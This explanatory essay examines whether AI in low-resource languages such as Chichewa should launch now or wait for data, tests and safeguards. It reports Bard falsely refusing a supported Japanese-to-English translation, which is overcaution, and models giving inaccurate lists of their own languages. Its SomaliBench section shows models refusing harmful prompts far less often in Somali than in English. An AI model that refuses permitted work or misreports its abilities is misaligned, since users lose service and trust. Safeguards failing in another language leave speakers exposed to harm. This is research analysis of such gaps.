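# The digital language divide in AI, and whether waiting for data and tools in other languages makes it permanent

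## What the digital language divide is

The digital language divide is the difference that people's language makes to what they can do with digital technology, separately from their income or internet connection. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made this divide more important because they learn nearly everything they can do from text, and some languages have far more text than others. The models work best in English and a few other languages, and worse, by widely varying amounts, in most of the 7,000 or so others. Developers and governments therefore have to choose between offering AI in a language before its data, tests and safeguards are good and holding it back, which risks leaving that language's speakers behind.

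Suppose a rural clinic in Malawi wants an AI health assistant in Chichewa, also known as Nyanja or Chewa. About 70% of Malawians speak the language, according to ITWeb's *Malawi develops Chichewa AI models*, and *Join Us for an Innovative Discussion on AI and Language Access* (2025), a notice from the Malawian university MUBAS, gives a total of over 20 million speakers. The clinic could start using an assistant this month without anyone having checked whether its advice about a feverish infant is reliable in Chichewa, or it could wait some years for a version that had been checked.

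Projects in Malawi already follow both courses. In Dowa district, community health volunteers use a chatbot in English and Chichewa that the software company Dimagi built into its CommCare app. They consult it when a household visit raises something they are unsure of, and they use it for drills on topics such as vaccine safety and maternal mental health. iAfrica reports that volunteers are more confident but gives no error rates. The World Bank, with Gates Foundation money, has started with data instead. It has gathered about 7,000 hours of Chichewa radio to train models on, according to Nation Online's *World Bank picks Malawi for first local language AI project* (2026), and health care is among the planned uses. Two more Chichewa health projects, one of them run by the World Health Organization, are among the 26 winners of Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*, which pays for open language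 data and tools.

### Language, income and connection

The digital language divide in AI is the gap in how well AI works for people who use different languages. A nurse who works in Chichewa gets a worse assistant than a colleague who works in English, even with a good phone and a good signal. The term "digital divide" first meant the gap between people who had computers and networks and people who did not. Researchers have since extended it to skills, use and performance, as *Translation and data ethics* (2026) recounts. The original gap is still large. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world, use the internet and that 2 billion remain offline. In Malawi, 73% of people lack regular internet access and 35% of adults have limited literacy, according to 2018 census data in Portulans Institute's *Introducing the Malawi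 Voice Data Commons*. Even a chatbot with flawless Chichewa would not help a household without a phone.

The two are harder to separate in data because the languages that technology serves worst tend to be spoken by poor people. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) cites earlier work by Blasi and colleagues, which found that the performance of language technology followed the economic power of a language's speakers and had little to do with how complex the language was.

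*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to separate the effect of language from that of income. It sorts 147 countries and economies by dominant language and compares the share of working-age people using AI. In 2025 that share was 9.9% where the dominant language had little data and 21.3% elsewhere. Adjusting for GDP per head, electricity, internet access and age reduced the gap to 2.1 percentage points, about a fifth of actual use in the low-resource group. Most of the raw gap is therefore associated with poverty, infrastructure and age.

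The estimate of the remainder is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 4% to 38%, and two of the four estimation methods give intervals that just include zero. The country labels are also crude, since each country gets one dominant language. Chad, Benin and the Democratic Republic of Congo count as high-resource, presumably because of French, which most people there do not speak at home. Misra and colleagues consider their estimate conservative. Language probably reduces adoption by itself, but by less than poverty does.

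### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little machine-readable data and few tools, however many people speak it. Misra and colleagues give Chichewa, Inuktitut and Guarani as examples. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) points out that the data that does exist is often poor in quality too, because it represents the language and its social setting badly.

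The standard classification comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language. The paper sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much unlabelled and labelled data each has. Unlabelled data is plain text, measured by the number of Wikipedia pages. Labelled data is text or speech that people have marked up for a purpose, such as sentences paired with translations, and is measured by the number of datasets in two large catalogues.

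| Class | Data in 2020 | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Left-Behinds | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, Scraping-Bys | Some plain text, almost nothing labelled | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3, Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled | Indonesian, Afrikaans, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
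| 4, Underdogs | Plenty of plain text, less labelled than class 5 | Russian, Vietnamese, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, Winners | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The number of people who speak a language does not determine how well it is represented online. Joshi and colleagues compare two official languages, one with 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, the other with 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles. In a starker case, Javanese has more than 69 million speakers and Icelandic about 320,000, but Khanna and Li (2025) observe in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* that Icelandic has the disproportionately large digital presence.

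Khanna and Li also prefer the term "systematically under-resourced" to "low-resource", which they argue makes scarcity sound like a property of the language rather than the result of institutions choosing to invest in some languages and not in others. That is fair as history, but the older term is still useful for describing how much data a developer has when starting work.

The classes date from 2020 and measure data, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Zulu was in class 2. In *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical tests in nine languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96% in English and 82.67% in Zulu on one task, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 82.67% and 54.67%. Claude therefore did as well in Zulu as DeepSeek did in English. The tests do not cover Chichewa, so a clinic in Malawi cannot look up the equivalent figure.

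### How a model learns a language

A language model starts as a very large collection of numbers with arbitrary values. Developers feed it text, have it predict the next word or piece of a word, and adjust the numbers so that the right piece becomes slightly more likely. They repeat this an enormous number of times, largely on text from web pages, and the model picks up grammar and facts as it learns to predict. In a second, much smaller stage, developers train it on instruction data, which are sample requests with good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it. The model learns a word that appears millions of times in the text much better than one that appears twice. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a test of whether models understand and produce individual words, found that scores were higher for languages with more Wikipedia documents. Most of its scores for Nyanja were in single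 digits.

English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, while its native speakers make up 5.1% of the world's population. The many people who use English as a second language explain some of the imbalance. Spanish, French, German, Russian and Mandarin each have roughly a tenth as much web text as English, and models handle them well, so a language does not need as much text as English, but most have far too little. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) notes that easily available data covers only around 1,500 languages. Speech on the radio and messages between friends mostly never reach the open web, so a language can be widely used in a country's daily life and still barely appear in training data. This is why the World Bank is interested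 in radio archives.

Cross-lingual transfer, in which ability gained in one language carries over to another that has little data, keeps models from failing completely in many languages. A model that has learned from English text that malaria causes fever may be able to state the same fact in Chichewa if it has seen enough Chichewa to connect the words. Some of that exposure is accidental, because web collections that developers label as one language contain passages in others. Developers also provide it deliberately, as in Microsoft's procedure for adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to languages including Chichewa and Inuktitut.

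Transfer works better between languages with similar structures, but results can differ widely even within a language family. Amharic and Arabic are both Semitic, yet in a test of matching sentences across languages that Joshi and colleagues cite, the error rate from English was 7.8% for Arabic and 60.71% for Amharic. Amharic has several grammatical features that the well-resourced languages lack. The figures come from a 2019 system, so only the pattern is of much use now.

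### The tools around the model

A developer needs tooling as well as data. Tooling is everything besides training data that it takes to build, test and protect a system in a language.

A tokenizer cuts text into the pieces, called tokens, that a model processes. Developers usually build one by finding which strings of letters occur most often in their text, so common English words stay whole and words from languages that are rarer in that text break into fragments. A Chichewa word can express what takes English several (*ndikudwala* means "I am ill"), so a tokenizer built mostly on English text tends to split it into many fragments. More fragments mean slower answers and, where users pay by the token, higher bills. The effect is worst for languages that, unlike Chichewa, don't use the Latin alphabet.

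A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers, and it measures performance only in the variety of a language that its writers used. FLORES+, a translation benchmark, includes Chichewa, and *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation* (2026) added the Nyanja of neighbouring Mozambique. Google's translation system scored 18.47 in Chichewa but 12.37 in Mozambican Nyanja, on a measure of overlap with a human translation. Extra training on the Mozambican varieties raised another system, NLLB-200, from 12.56 to 17.89 in Mozambican Nyanja but lowered its Chichewa score from 14.70 to 11.06. A clinic on the Mozambican side of the border could therefore be badly misled by a good score for "Chichewa".

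Many questions about a model's output, such as whether an explanation is clear, have no agreed answer, so developers need raters to read and grade it. In Malawi, researchers had 24 community health volunteers chat with five versions of a Chichewa chatbot, then asked 22 others to grade four transcripts each without knowing which version had produced them. The results, reported in *Human review for post-training improvement of low-resource language performance* (2024), suggest that better-worded instructions to the model may improve its usefulness in Chichewa. The test is inexpensive and sensible, but the volunteers graded language and usefulness, and a fluent answer can still give the wrong dose. Developers increasingly use another language model as the rater. Peppin and colleagues warn that these models are likely to be less reliable in the languages where human raters are hardest to find.

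Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, until it can predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then use its scores to train the main model to give the kind of answers people prefer. If all the comparisons were in English, the reward model's scores for a Chichewa answer depend entirely on how well the preferences it learned from English carry over.

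A guard model is a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, so that the system can block unsafe ones. Other safeguards include safety training, monitoring, human help and a way to complain. Safeguards are weaker in many languages than in English, and vocabulary is an obvious weak point. Devex reports that a South African team building an HIV chatbot for girls and women found that language models did not recognise a common local word for a sexually transmitted disease in men. A guard model that did not recognise such a word could let a dangerous answer through or block a harmless question.

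### Three kinds of Anglocentrism

Anglocentrism means treating English as the default, and people use the word for separate complaints about data, tooling and norms.

Anglocentrism in data is the simplest kind. The datasets that teach models to follow instructions, for instance, are almost entirely in English. Anglocentrism in tooling means, for example, that a developer can test an English health assistant on many ready-made medical exams but has to commission one for Chichewa. Anglocentrism in norms concerns what a system treats as normal or correct. Peppin and colleagues find that most models reflect a largely North American viewpoint. An assistant might tell a mother in Dowa, in perfect Chichewa, to ring her paediatrician, when the person who comes to the house is a volunteer with a phone.

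Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. If a developer machine-translated a large amount of English medical text into Chichewa, the data shortage would ease. But the reference to the paediatrician would remain, because translated text often lacks cultural understanding, according to Stanford HAI, and there would still be no Chichewa exam to show whether the model had improved. Malawian radio is a better source of local norms, but 7,000 hours of it would not provide a guard model. A new tokenizer would make Chichewa cheaper to process but would not add any facts about Malawi.

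### Deploy now, wait, or go by steps

The clinic's first option is to deploy now. Defenders of this option can point out that the alternative today is often a volunteer with minimal training, and they have some evidence from Rwanda. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers there and compared the answers of five language models with those of local clinicians, grading a subset of 524 question-and-answer pairs. The models scored higher than the clinicians on all 11 measures. Their answers were slightly worse in Kinyarwanda but still rated above the clinicians'. However, the study graded written answers, and no patient acted on them. The Amharic case is also a reason not to assume that a good result in Kinyarwanda will carry over to Chichewa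 just because both are Bantu languages.

The second option is to wait until specified data, tests or safeguards exist before offering the service. Waiting spares patients the errors of an unchecked assistant, but it also denies them whatever good the assistant would have done in the meantime. The more serious worry is entrenchment, where the delay leaves the gap larger even after the wait is over.

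The third is a gradual rollout. The clinic might give the assistant to trained nurses before mothers, or start with reminders about vaccination dates and leave questions about a feverish infant for later. The assistant would have to pass a test before each further step.

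## What it means to support a language, and what it means to wait

When a clinic holds back a Chichewa assistant, a nurse or a mother with a smartphone can still type a question in Chichewa into ChatGPT or Claude and will probably get an answer in the same language. Their makers, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not have to decide to offer Chichewa for this to happen. So it is unclear what a company or a clinic withholds when it waits.

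### Languages that nobody chose

*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses the term "incidental multilingualism" for ability in many languages that arises as a side effect of other decisions, mainly the decision to train on huge amounts of mixed web text. Its opposite is multilingualism by design, in which the developer makes ability in each language a goal from the start, defines success, and plans the data, model, tests and release accordingly.

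The accidental part can be large. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) examined 780 billion tokens of training text for PaLM, an earlier Google model, and found that 1.4% of the natural-language examples contained two languages. These examples included more than 30 million translated pairs linking English with 44 other languages. Nobody had put them there to teach translation, but they help explain why the model could translate. Prompts built from these pairs raised PaLM's scores for translating out of English by 14 points on average, on a 100-point scale.

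A model can be multilingual by design to varying degrees. Mukherjee and colleagues credit the Aya project, from the company Cohere, with moving towards multilingual design, at least in its data. One of its models, Aya-23, gave up breadth to do better in 23 chosen languages. A model like this still has some ability in other languages, though by accident rather than by design.

### What five models claimed, and what they did

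Mukherjee and colleagues tested five leading models of early 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since. The researchers asked each model which languages it supports, using 20 English wordings that included a bare request for a list and a request for a list to use in procurement. They then had each model write a sentence in every language on each of its lists, and ran the sentences through GlotLID, a program that identifies languages.

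The lists were very unstable. The number of languages a model named at least once ranged from 18 for Gemini to 187 for both GPT-5.4 and Claude. Of the 183 languages that Llama named at least once, only English was on all 20 of its lists. The sentence check cut the longest lists by a quarter or more.

A model has no access to an inventory of its training data, so it generates a list of its languages as it generates any other text, and small changes in wording can change the list. An official preparing a tender therefore learns almost nothing from asking a chatbot whether it supports Chichewa.

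In each of 203 languages, the researchers then asked the models to write a short story, hold a conversation with a language learner, translate to and from English, and write Python code from a description. In 141 of the languages, the models also had to write something longer. The researchers say they explicitly allowed the models to refuse, but the sample prompts they print include that permission for the stories and translations and not for the conversations or the code.

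The models rarely refused. On the shorter tasks, they usually attempted more than 94% of requests, and often more than 98%, but they succeeded much less often. Claude's code did best, passing its tests 85.5% of the time. Qwen's passed 59.4% of the time, even though 87% of it was valid Python. Translations out of English scored between 25 and 35 on a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation.

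In the longer writing task, all five models wrote almost entirely in the requested language when it was one with plentiful data. For languages with virtually no data (class 0 in the classification by Joshi and colleagues), the share of text in the right language fell to 70% for Llama and 74% for GPT-5.4. Gemini, which had named the fewest languages, had the highest share at 89%.

A smaller trial tested software agents, which may encounter other languages in web pages and documents even when no user types them. Seven agents with roles such as doctor and lawyer answered general-knowledge questions together. They got 75.0% right when they all worked in English and 67.5% when they worked in different languages. The trial cannot show whether the lower score came from trouble understanding the questions or one another.

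Machine-translated prompts weaken the main experiment. A program that estimates translation quality gave them an average score of 0.49 in class 0 and 0.82 in class 4. Mukherjee and colleagues found that estimated quality was only weakly related to success in the poorest classes, so they treat bad translation as noise rather than the main cause of the gap. That is reasonable, but the noise may not be small. When medical experts corrected the machine-translated questions in *HealMed*, the tested models' accuracy in Zulu rose or fell by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Differences of that size between models in Mukherjee and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

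GlotLID also makes mistakes. It gave the exact label expected for 81.4% of samples whose language the researchers already knew. Some of the examples of models contradicting themselves are weaker than they look. GPT-5.4 "denied" Tagalog when the question contained a catalogue number, Q34057, instead of the language's name, and the "Banjar" sentence that Qwen translated is ordinary Indonesian.

The choice of languages probably makes the models look better than they are. The long writing test included 14 of the more than 2,000 languages in Class 0, and a translation system already covered all 14. Even so, the gap between how often the models tried and how often they succeeded is too large for these faults to explain.

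### Three meanings of "support"

Mukherjee and colleagues separate three things people mean when they say a model supports a language: the model says it supports the language when asked, it produces text recognisably in the language, or it reliably performs a real task in the language. Only the third is useful to the clinic, and it is what "language support" means from here on.

Users notice fluency first, so they can easily mistake text in the right language for reliable performance. *HealMed* reports that across the ten models that wrote free-form medical answers, 30.9% of the Zulu answers were in the wrong language or mixed languages, and 64.2% had problems with medical terms. So at least a third of the answers had no problem with the choice of language but still got the terminology wrong. A reader with no medical training would have trouble spotting these errors.

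The averages hide a lot of variation, since eight of the ten models were open or specialised medical models. GPT-5.4 scored about as well in Thai, Swahili and Zulu (4.35 out of 5) as in the better-resourced languages (4.31), as graded by another language model. A weak model was also unlikely to refuse questions, so users would have little warning that its answers were poor. Of the four company models checked for refusals, only GPT-4o, the oldest, refused any Zulu questions, and it refused 2%.

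Reliability also depends on the task. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of Mirandese, a small language of Portugal. A model that is very good at Spanish and Portuguese might follow an instruction in Mirandese well but reply in terrible Mirandese. That might be good enough for a nurse who reads Portuguese. In their tests, GPT-5.4 was best at translation, Claude at code and Gemini at keeping to the hardest languages, so a buyer could not have chosen between them by comparing the number of "supported languages".

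### What the companies publish

In a footnote, Mukherjee and colleagues say that no major provider publishes an official list of supported languages. That is wrong today. Google lists 109 languages, including Chichewa, that all Gemini models can understand and that those producing text can respond in. The list was not a reaction to the paper, because an older Google page for developers, *Available languages*, already named 38.

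Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* also has a list, which names 12 languages for Llama 4 but not Chichewa. The same 12 appear in the document's suggested instructions for developers to give the model.

The footnote is more accurate about the other three companies. OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT* lists 59 languages that ChatGPT "currently supports", but the page is about the language of the menus, and the list omits English. OpenAI gives no list to developers who build on its models, but describes the models as optimised for English and invites prompts in any language. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* says that Claude works in "most world languages" and tells developers to test the ones they need. Alibaba's Qwen team advertises 201 languages and dialects.

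| Model tested | Languages on all 20 of its lists | On at least one list | Left after the sentence check | What the company publishes now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 187 | 134 | 59 languages for ChatGPT, no list for developers |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 | 187 | 140 | Scores in 15 languages for newer models, no full list |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 18 | 17 | 109 languages |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 183 | 134 | 12 languages |
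| Qwen 3.5 397B | 7 | 41 | 35 | A total of 201 languages and dialects |

The models' own lists of supported languages differ widely from the companies' lists. Gemini listed at most 18 languages, while Google lists 109. Llama listed up to 183, while Meta lists 12.

A narrower version of the complaint is justified. Google claims that its models can understand and respond in the languages it lists, but gives no figures for how well they do so in each one. Anthropic comes closest to publishing evidence, with a table that shows each model's score on a general-knowledge test as a percentage of its score in English. In Yoruba, the weakest language shown, scores range from 98.5% for Claude Fable 5.2 to 87.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The table covers 15 of the test's 42 languages. None of these documents reports safety results by language, so the clinic can find out that Google lists Chichewa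 but not whether Gemini's safeguards work in it.

### Four ways to wait

"Waiting" can mean at least four policies, which differ in who is left without access and who is exposed to a system that nobody has tested in their language.

The mildest form of waiting is not to advertise the language. Anthropic offers menus in ten languages, but its *How to use Claude in your preferred language* tells users that they can chat with Claude in any language. Not advertising a language mainly hurts institutions, such as a health ministry that will go without the chatbot because it needs a company's assurance before it signs a contract. People who never find out that the chatbot works in their language will also go without. Everyone else will keep using it and be exposed to any mistakes it makes in that language.

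The developer of an open-weight model may not know that this is happening. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, once someone has downloaded Llama, Meta cannot see the prompts or the answers unless the user shares them. If an app built on Llama repeatedly gave bad medical advice in Chichewa, Meta would have no way of noticing on its own.

A company can also leave out some features in a language. Google offers Gmail's "Help me write" tool in eight languages, none of them African in origin. Google's *Change Gemini's language* notes that some features of the Gemini app are missing in some languages, although the app replies to typed prompts in every language it supports. The feature left out determines who is excluded. If a company left speech out of a Chichewa assistant, it would mostly exclude the roughly one-third of Malawian adults with limited literacy, while people who read and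 write easily would still use the untested text version. Leaving out speech would therefore exclude people based on their schooling, which has little to do with how badly a wrong answer could hurt them.

Refusing to answer in the language is a much stricter policy, and Google tried something like it in 2023 with Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Bard officially worked in US English, Japanese and Korean. When Slator's *Google Bard on Machine Translation* tested it, Bard replied that it could translate between 133 languages, but then refused to work in any except the official three. It also refused to translate from Japanese into English, a false refusal because both languages were officially supported.

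When a chatbot refuses to answer in a language, people who speak only that language lose the service completely, while bilingual users can switch to English. Refusal does protect people from that company's errors, and Mukherjee and colleagues favour it, with a pointer to safer help, where a model is unreliable. But it covers only one product. ChatGPT was already handling dozens of languages when Bard was turning people away. Users who are refused can go to a less careful competitor, or use a translation tool for both the question and the answer, and each translation adds another chance of getting a dose or a symptom wrong.

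The last option is to bar high-stakes uses. A company might let people draft letters and practise English in Chichewa but block questions about illness. The mother with the feverish infant then loses access, and she may have had the most to gain. People who use the assistant for letters are still exposed to its mistakes, though these usually matter less. Some medical questions will get past the block, leaving the people who ask them exposed too. The block needs a classifier that can recognise medical questions in Chichewa, and a developer who lacks the tools to test an assistant in that language is unlikely to have a good one.

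An easier option is to ban medical advice in untested languages by contract. Meta's terms already forbid using Llama to operate critical infrastructure such as a power grid. A similar rule would stop a hospital with a legal department, but it would do little to stop a careless app maker, whose users Meta cannot see.

### When only the safeguards wait

Except for outright refusal, all these policies still allow a lot of use in languages that haven't been tested. They can also delay or prevent the work that a company does when it officially launches a language. When Bard opened in more than 40 further languages in July 2023, its product director said that the team had needed people to try to provoke harmful answers in each of them, according to Gizmodo's *Google Bard Can Now Chat With You in Spanish, Arabic, and Chinese*. A language that a company never launches may never get this testing,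 even though the model answers in it.

In one test, models still answered in Somali when it was not on their list of supported languages, but mainly with fewer refusals of harmful prompts. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful prompts in English and in Somali. Gemma-2-9B, from a family that Google supports only in English, refused all 100 in English and 60 in Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 in English and 7 in Somali. The model from the Aya-23 family, whose 23 chosen languages do not include Somali, refused 83 in English and 5 in Somali. These are older models, and a failure to refuse is not always dangerous, since some of the Somali answers may have been nonsense.

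This does not mean that companies should launch everywhere at once. A launch helps only if testing comes with it, and adding a name to a list of 109 languages does not prove that it did. A launch also brings in more users. Suppose 10,000 people in Malawi already put medical questions in Chichewa to a chatbot that nobody has tested in the language, and 4% of them, or 400 people, get dangerous advice. A launch with proper safeguards might halve the rate to 2% but raise the number of users to 30,000, so that 600 people get dangerous advice. Without safeguards, 1,200 would. The launch with safeguards would be worse than no launch if the 20,000 new users would otherwise have seen a nurse, but quite possibly better if they would otherwise have had no advice.

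## The argument that waiting entrenches inequality

Many people who oppose waiting worry about what will happen to languages such as Chichewa over the next twenty years, which a count of how many people get dangerous advice in one year doesn't measure. They accept that an early assistant will make mistakes, but they think a language that starts late may never get a good assistant.

Spelled out in full, their argument has five premises:

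1. Access to AI now is a real benefit to a language's speakers.
2. Use brings data, revenue, skills and attention, and these improve the system.
3. Languages that already have a service gain all of this in the meantime.
4. Their lead is hard to undo later.
5. The tools for a language will not mature unless people use AI in it.

If all five are true, a service withheld until it is good will never become good, and speakers would be better off using a poor one now.

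Most advocates make only part of this argument. Peppin and colleagues, who work at the AI company Cohere, describe a "vicious cycle" that widens the gap between languages. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. A model that writes good English and poor Chichewa can produce useful training material for the next English model, but much less for the next Chichewa one. AI raters are also weak in languages like Chichewa, so developers cannot easily tell whether a change has helped.

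This cycle concerns data and tests, though, and it would continue even if every company launched in Chichewa tomorrow. Peppin and colleagues recommend remedies such as paying for datasets and computing power and encouraging companies to report performance by language, none of which requires a clinic to use an untested assistant.

Mark Suzman, the chief executive of the Gates Foundation, made a related argument in September 2026, when the foundation announced a coalition of 60 organisations to improve AI in neglected languages. According to the Associated Press article *Gates Foundation aims to make AI accessible to more languages* (2026), he wants the work to continue "full speed ahead" even as some of the largest AI companies urge their industry to slow the development of advanced models. He neither expects nor calls for a freeze on AI, but said that if one happened today, "we would want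 to be building these language sets and making them usable".

Suzman thinks that today's models could already help people who are now shut out. His remark therefore depends only on the first premise and not on the fear of a growing lead, since a freeze would stop English from pulling further ahead. He also wants governments to regulate AI's effects on cybersecurity and children's development. His remark is a reason to start building Chichewa data and tools at once, but it does not establish when a clinic should let patients use them.

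### A late start and a lasting gap

Suppose a good Chichewa assistant would prevent 1,000 serious medical mistakes a year in Malawi's clinics. If the clinics wait five years for it, 5,000 mistakes happen that it could have prevented. That is serious harm, but it stops growing when the clinics get the assistant. The delay entrenches inequality only if it also makes the assistant permanently worse. If the late start meant that the assistant prevented only 600 mistakes a year, 400 more mistakes would happen every year, indefinitely, than with the better assistant.

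A health ministry can weigh 5,000 mistakes against the harm that an untested assistant would do over the same five years, but a permanent loss would outweigh almost any harm from a bad first few years. The claim that waiting entrenches the gap is therefore powerful, and it needs its own evidence. An advocate can show that waiting is harmful just by showing that access is a benefit, but to show entrenchment, they must also show that the lead lasts and that the language's tools cannot catch up during the wait.

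### Who gains from early access

The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* observes that the information farmers, teachers and health workers need already exists, but often fails to reach them because the tools that provide it do not work in their languages. This is a persuasive case for access to something like a vaccination calendar. The Rwandan study, in which models' written answers scored higher than local clinicians', suggests that the case may hold for harder questions too.

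But the coalition also concedes that inaccurate translation could lead to poor decisions. The foundation gives an example from Malawi in which a pregnant woman says that her water has broken, and the model's English translation, as the Associated Press reports it, is that she has "thrown away water". A midwife who read only the English might not realise that labour was starting. The benefit in the first premise therefore depends on language support in the strict sense, which a chatbot that merely produces Chichewa may not provide.

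*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) puts this in terms of three divides that researchers have also used to describe earlier technologies: who has access to the technology, what people do with it, and who is harmed by it. Because models perform unequally on safety tests in different languages, progress on access and use could make a divide in harm more likely. A rushed launch in Chichewa, for example, might reduce inequality in access but increase inequality in harm.

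Waiting also takes nothing from people who could not have used the service anyway. *Structural Silence* (2026), a study of Bengali, reports that 36.5% of people in rural Bangladesh use the internet, compared with 71.4% in towns and cities. An online assistant in Bengali would therefore not reach most people in rural Bangladesh, where it might have done the most good. An estimate of the harm from a delay should count the speakers who are online and would use the service, who may be far fewer than the total.

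### Speakers who want something else

Some critics doubt that inclusion in present systems is a benefit. In *Diversity and Language Technology*, Helm, Bella and colleagues (2023) do not join the call to bridge the divide by absorbing all the world's languages into existing systems. They argue that many tools have a "techno-linguistic bias", meaning that their design prevents them from properly representing the language they are supposed to serve.

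Helm and colleagues' examples are mostly words that English lacks. A speaker in South India may have to choose among 16 terms for a cousin, depending on the cousin's age and sex and the side of the family, and choosing correctly is basic politeness. A system built around English concepts, with only one slot for "cousin", could count as covering the language and still make its users sound rude. Helm and colleagues consider this an injustice as well as a technical fault, because it forces people to describe their lives in concepts that other people devised. They think extending such systems to more languages can do more harm than good.

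The vocabulary problem is probably worse in a dictionary organised around English meanings than in a language model trained on plenty of text by Tamil speakers, since the model can learn the 16 words from use. The objection is stronger when it concerns norms, as with the assistant that tells a mother in Dowa to ring her paediatrician. Helm and colleagues do not want languages left out either. They acknowledge that digital representation is urgent for many Swahili speakers, and they praise a Scottish Gaelic lexicon of about 10,000 words that local experts helped to create. They ask developers to build systems together with the speakers. Doing that properly takes time, so anyone who accepts this condition has a reason to hold back a system built without the speakers.

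Steven Bird, a linguist who has lived and worked in an Aboriginal community in northern Australia, starts from what speakers want. In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, Bird (2022) distinguishes standardised languages, which have writing, schools and mass media, from local languages, which are small and mainly spoken. People who speak a local language commonly use a more widely spoken one for trade, school or dealing with officials. In a later talk, Bird (2024) put the number of oral languages used alongside a more widely spoken language at more than 6,500.

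In Bird's experience, people in these communities are keen to pass their language on to their children and have little interest in turning it into data. He quotes Kuhn, a researcher on Indigenous languages in Canada, whose team found that only the Inuit, of the communities it had spoken with, showed much interest in machine translation between their ancestral language and English or French. The others were more interested in tools for learning the language. Bird changed his own plans for the same reason. In *Multiword Expressions and the Low-Resource Scenario* (2022), he recalls finding no obvious local role for speech recognition or translation, and turning to other work under the authority of the elders.

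Better translation would not always have helped. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Australian authorities told Aboriginal communities to keep apart from each other. Bird points out that this made little sense in overcrowded houses, and Yolŋu elders objected that the campaign had bypassed them and ignored the family groups through which their people stay well. They asked the authorities to work out the message with them. An AI system could have translated the original instruction perfectly into Yolŋu languages without solving any of these problems.

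These are good reasons not to assume that every community wants a chatbot. They apply much less to Chichewa, which has a large radio archive and is spoken by most people in Malawi. Bird himself wants language technology to keep expanding among languages that are standardised or could be, such as Zulu. Many languages that developers call low-resource are widely spoken. Helm and colleagues list 80 million speakers for Swahili, 77 million for Hausa and 40 million for Pashto.

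Some of these people read no other language, so they have no wider language to use instead. The totals overstate their number, because they include second-language speakers and people who also read English, French or Urdu. But Hausa and Swahili also serve as wider languages for speakers of many smaller ones. Bird recommends better support for such wider languages, because local people can then pass information on to speakers of the smaller ones. His advice would make Hausa and Swahili high priorities.

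So the first premise is true of a mother who reads only Chichewa, has a phone and can get a reliable answer, but it is doubtful for someone who already uses English at the clinic and wants help teaching a grandchild the old stories.

### What use brings to a language

Use can improve a technology. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, W. Brian Arthur (1983) gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once designers had experience of them in the air. An AI assistant should benefit in the same way, because patients ask questions that test writers didn't think of, in spellings and slang that datasets lack. Use can expose faults such as the South African HIV team's missing word for a sexually transmitted disease.

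The other gains in the second premise, revenue and data, are less certain. Revenue depends on whether users can pay as well as on how many there are, and Khanna and Li observe that companies mainly optimise commercial AI for high-income markets. Twenty million Chichewa speakers might bring in less money than a few hundred thousand Norwegians. A developer gains data from users only if it can see that data and is allowed to use it. Meta, for example, cannot see what people type into apps built on Llama.

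A poor service may not attract much use in the local language. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* found that English was especially over-represented in chatbot use in countries where models did badly on tests in the main language. This may be partly because English is the language of school and office in some of those countries. But if bilingual users switch to English when the local version is weak, launching a weak Chichewa version would yield few Chichewa conversations to learn from. The premise would then work best for languages in which models are already nearly good enough.

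A language can attract attention without a product launch. Chenai Chair leads the African Languages Hub of Masakhane, a grassroots network that builds language technology for Africa. Chair (2026), in *Linguistic Diversity*, recalls that before the pandemic people ridiculed advocates of African-language AI and told them that Africa's problem was internet access. Volunteers built datasets anyway. The subject is fashionable now that companies see new markets, and Chair worries about a rush without safeguards.

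Such volunteer work also counts against the fifth premise, that tools will not mature without use. Cohere's Aya project had 3,000 collaborators from 119 countries, and people wrote or checked more than 200,000 examples in 65 languages, according to Peppin and colleagues. The project also trained its first model, Aya 101, to refuse harmful requests by having it imitate a model that already responded safely. Human experts judged that this cut harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78–89%. Data and safeguards can therefore develop considerably before a language has any paying customers.

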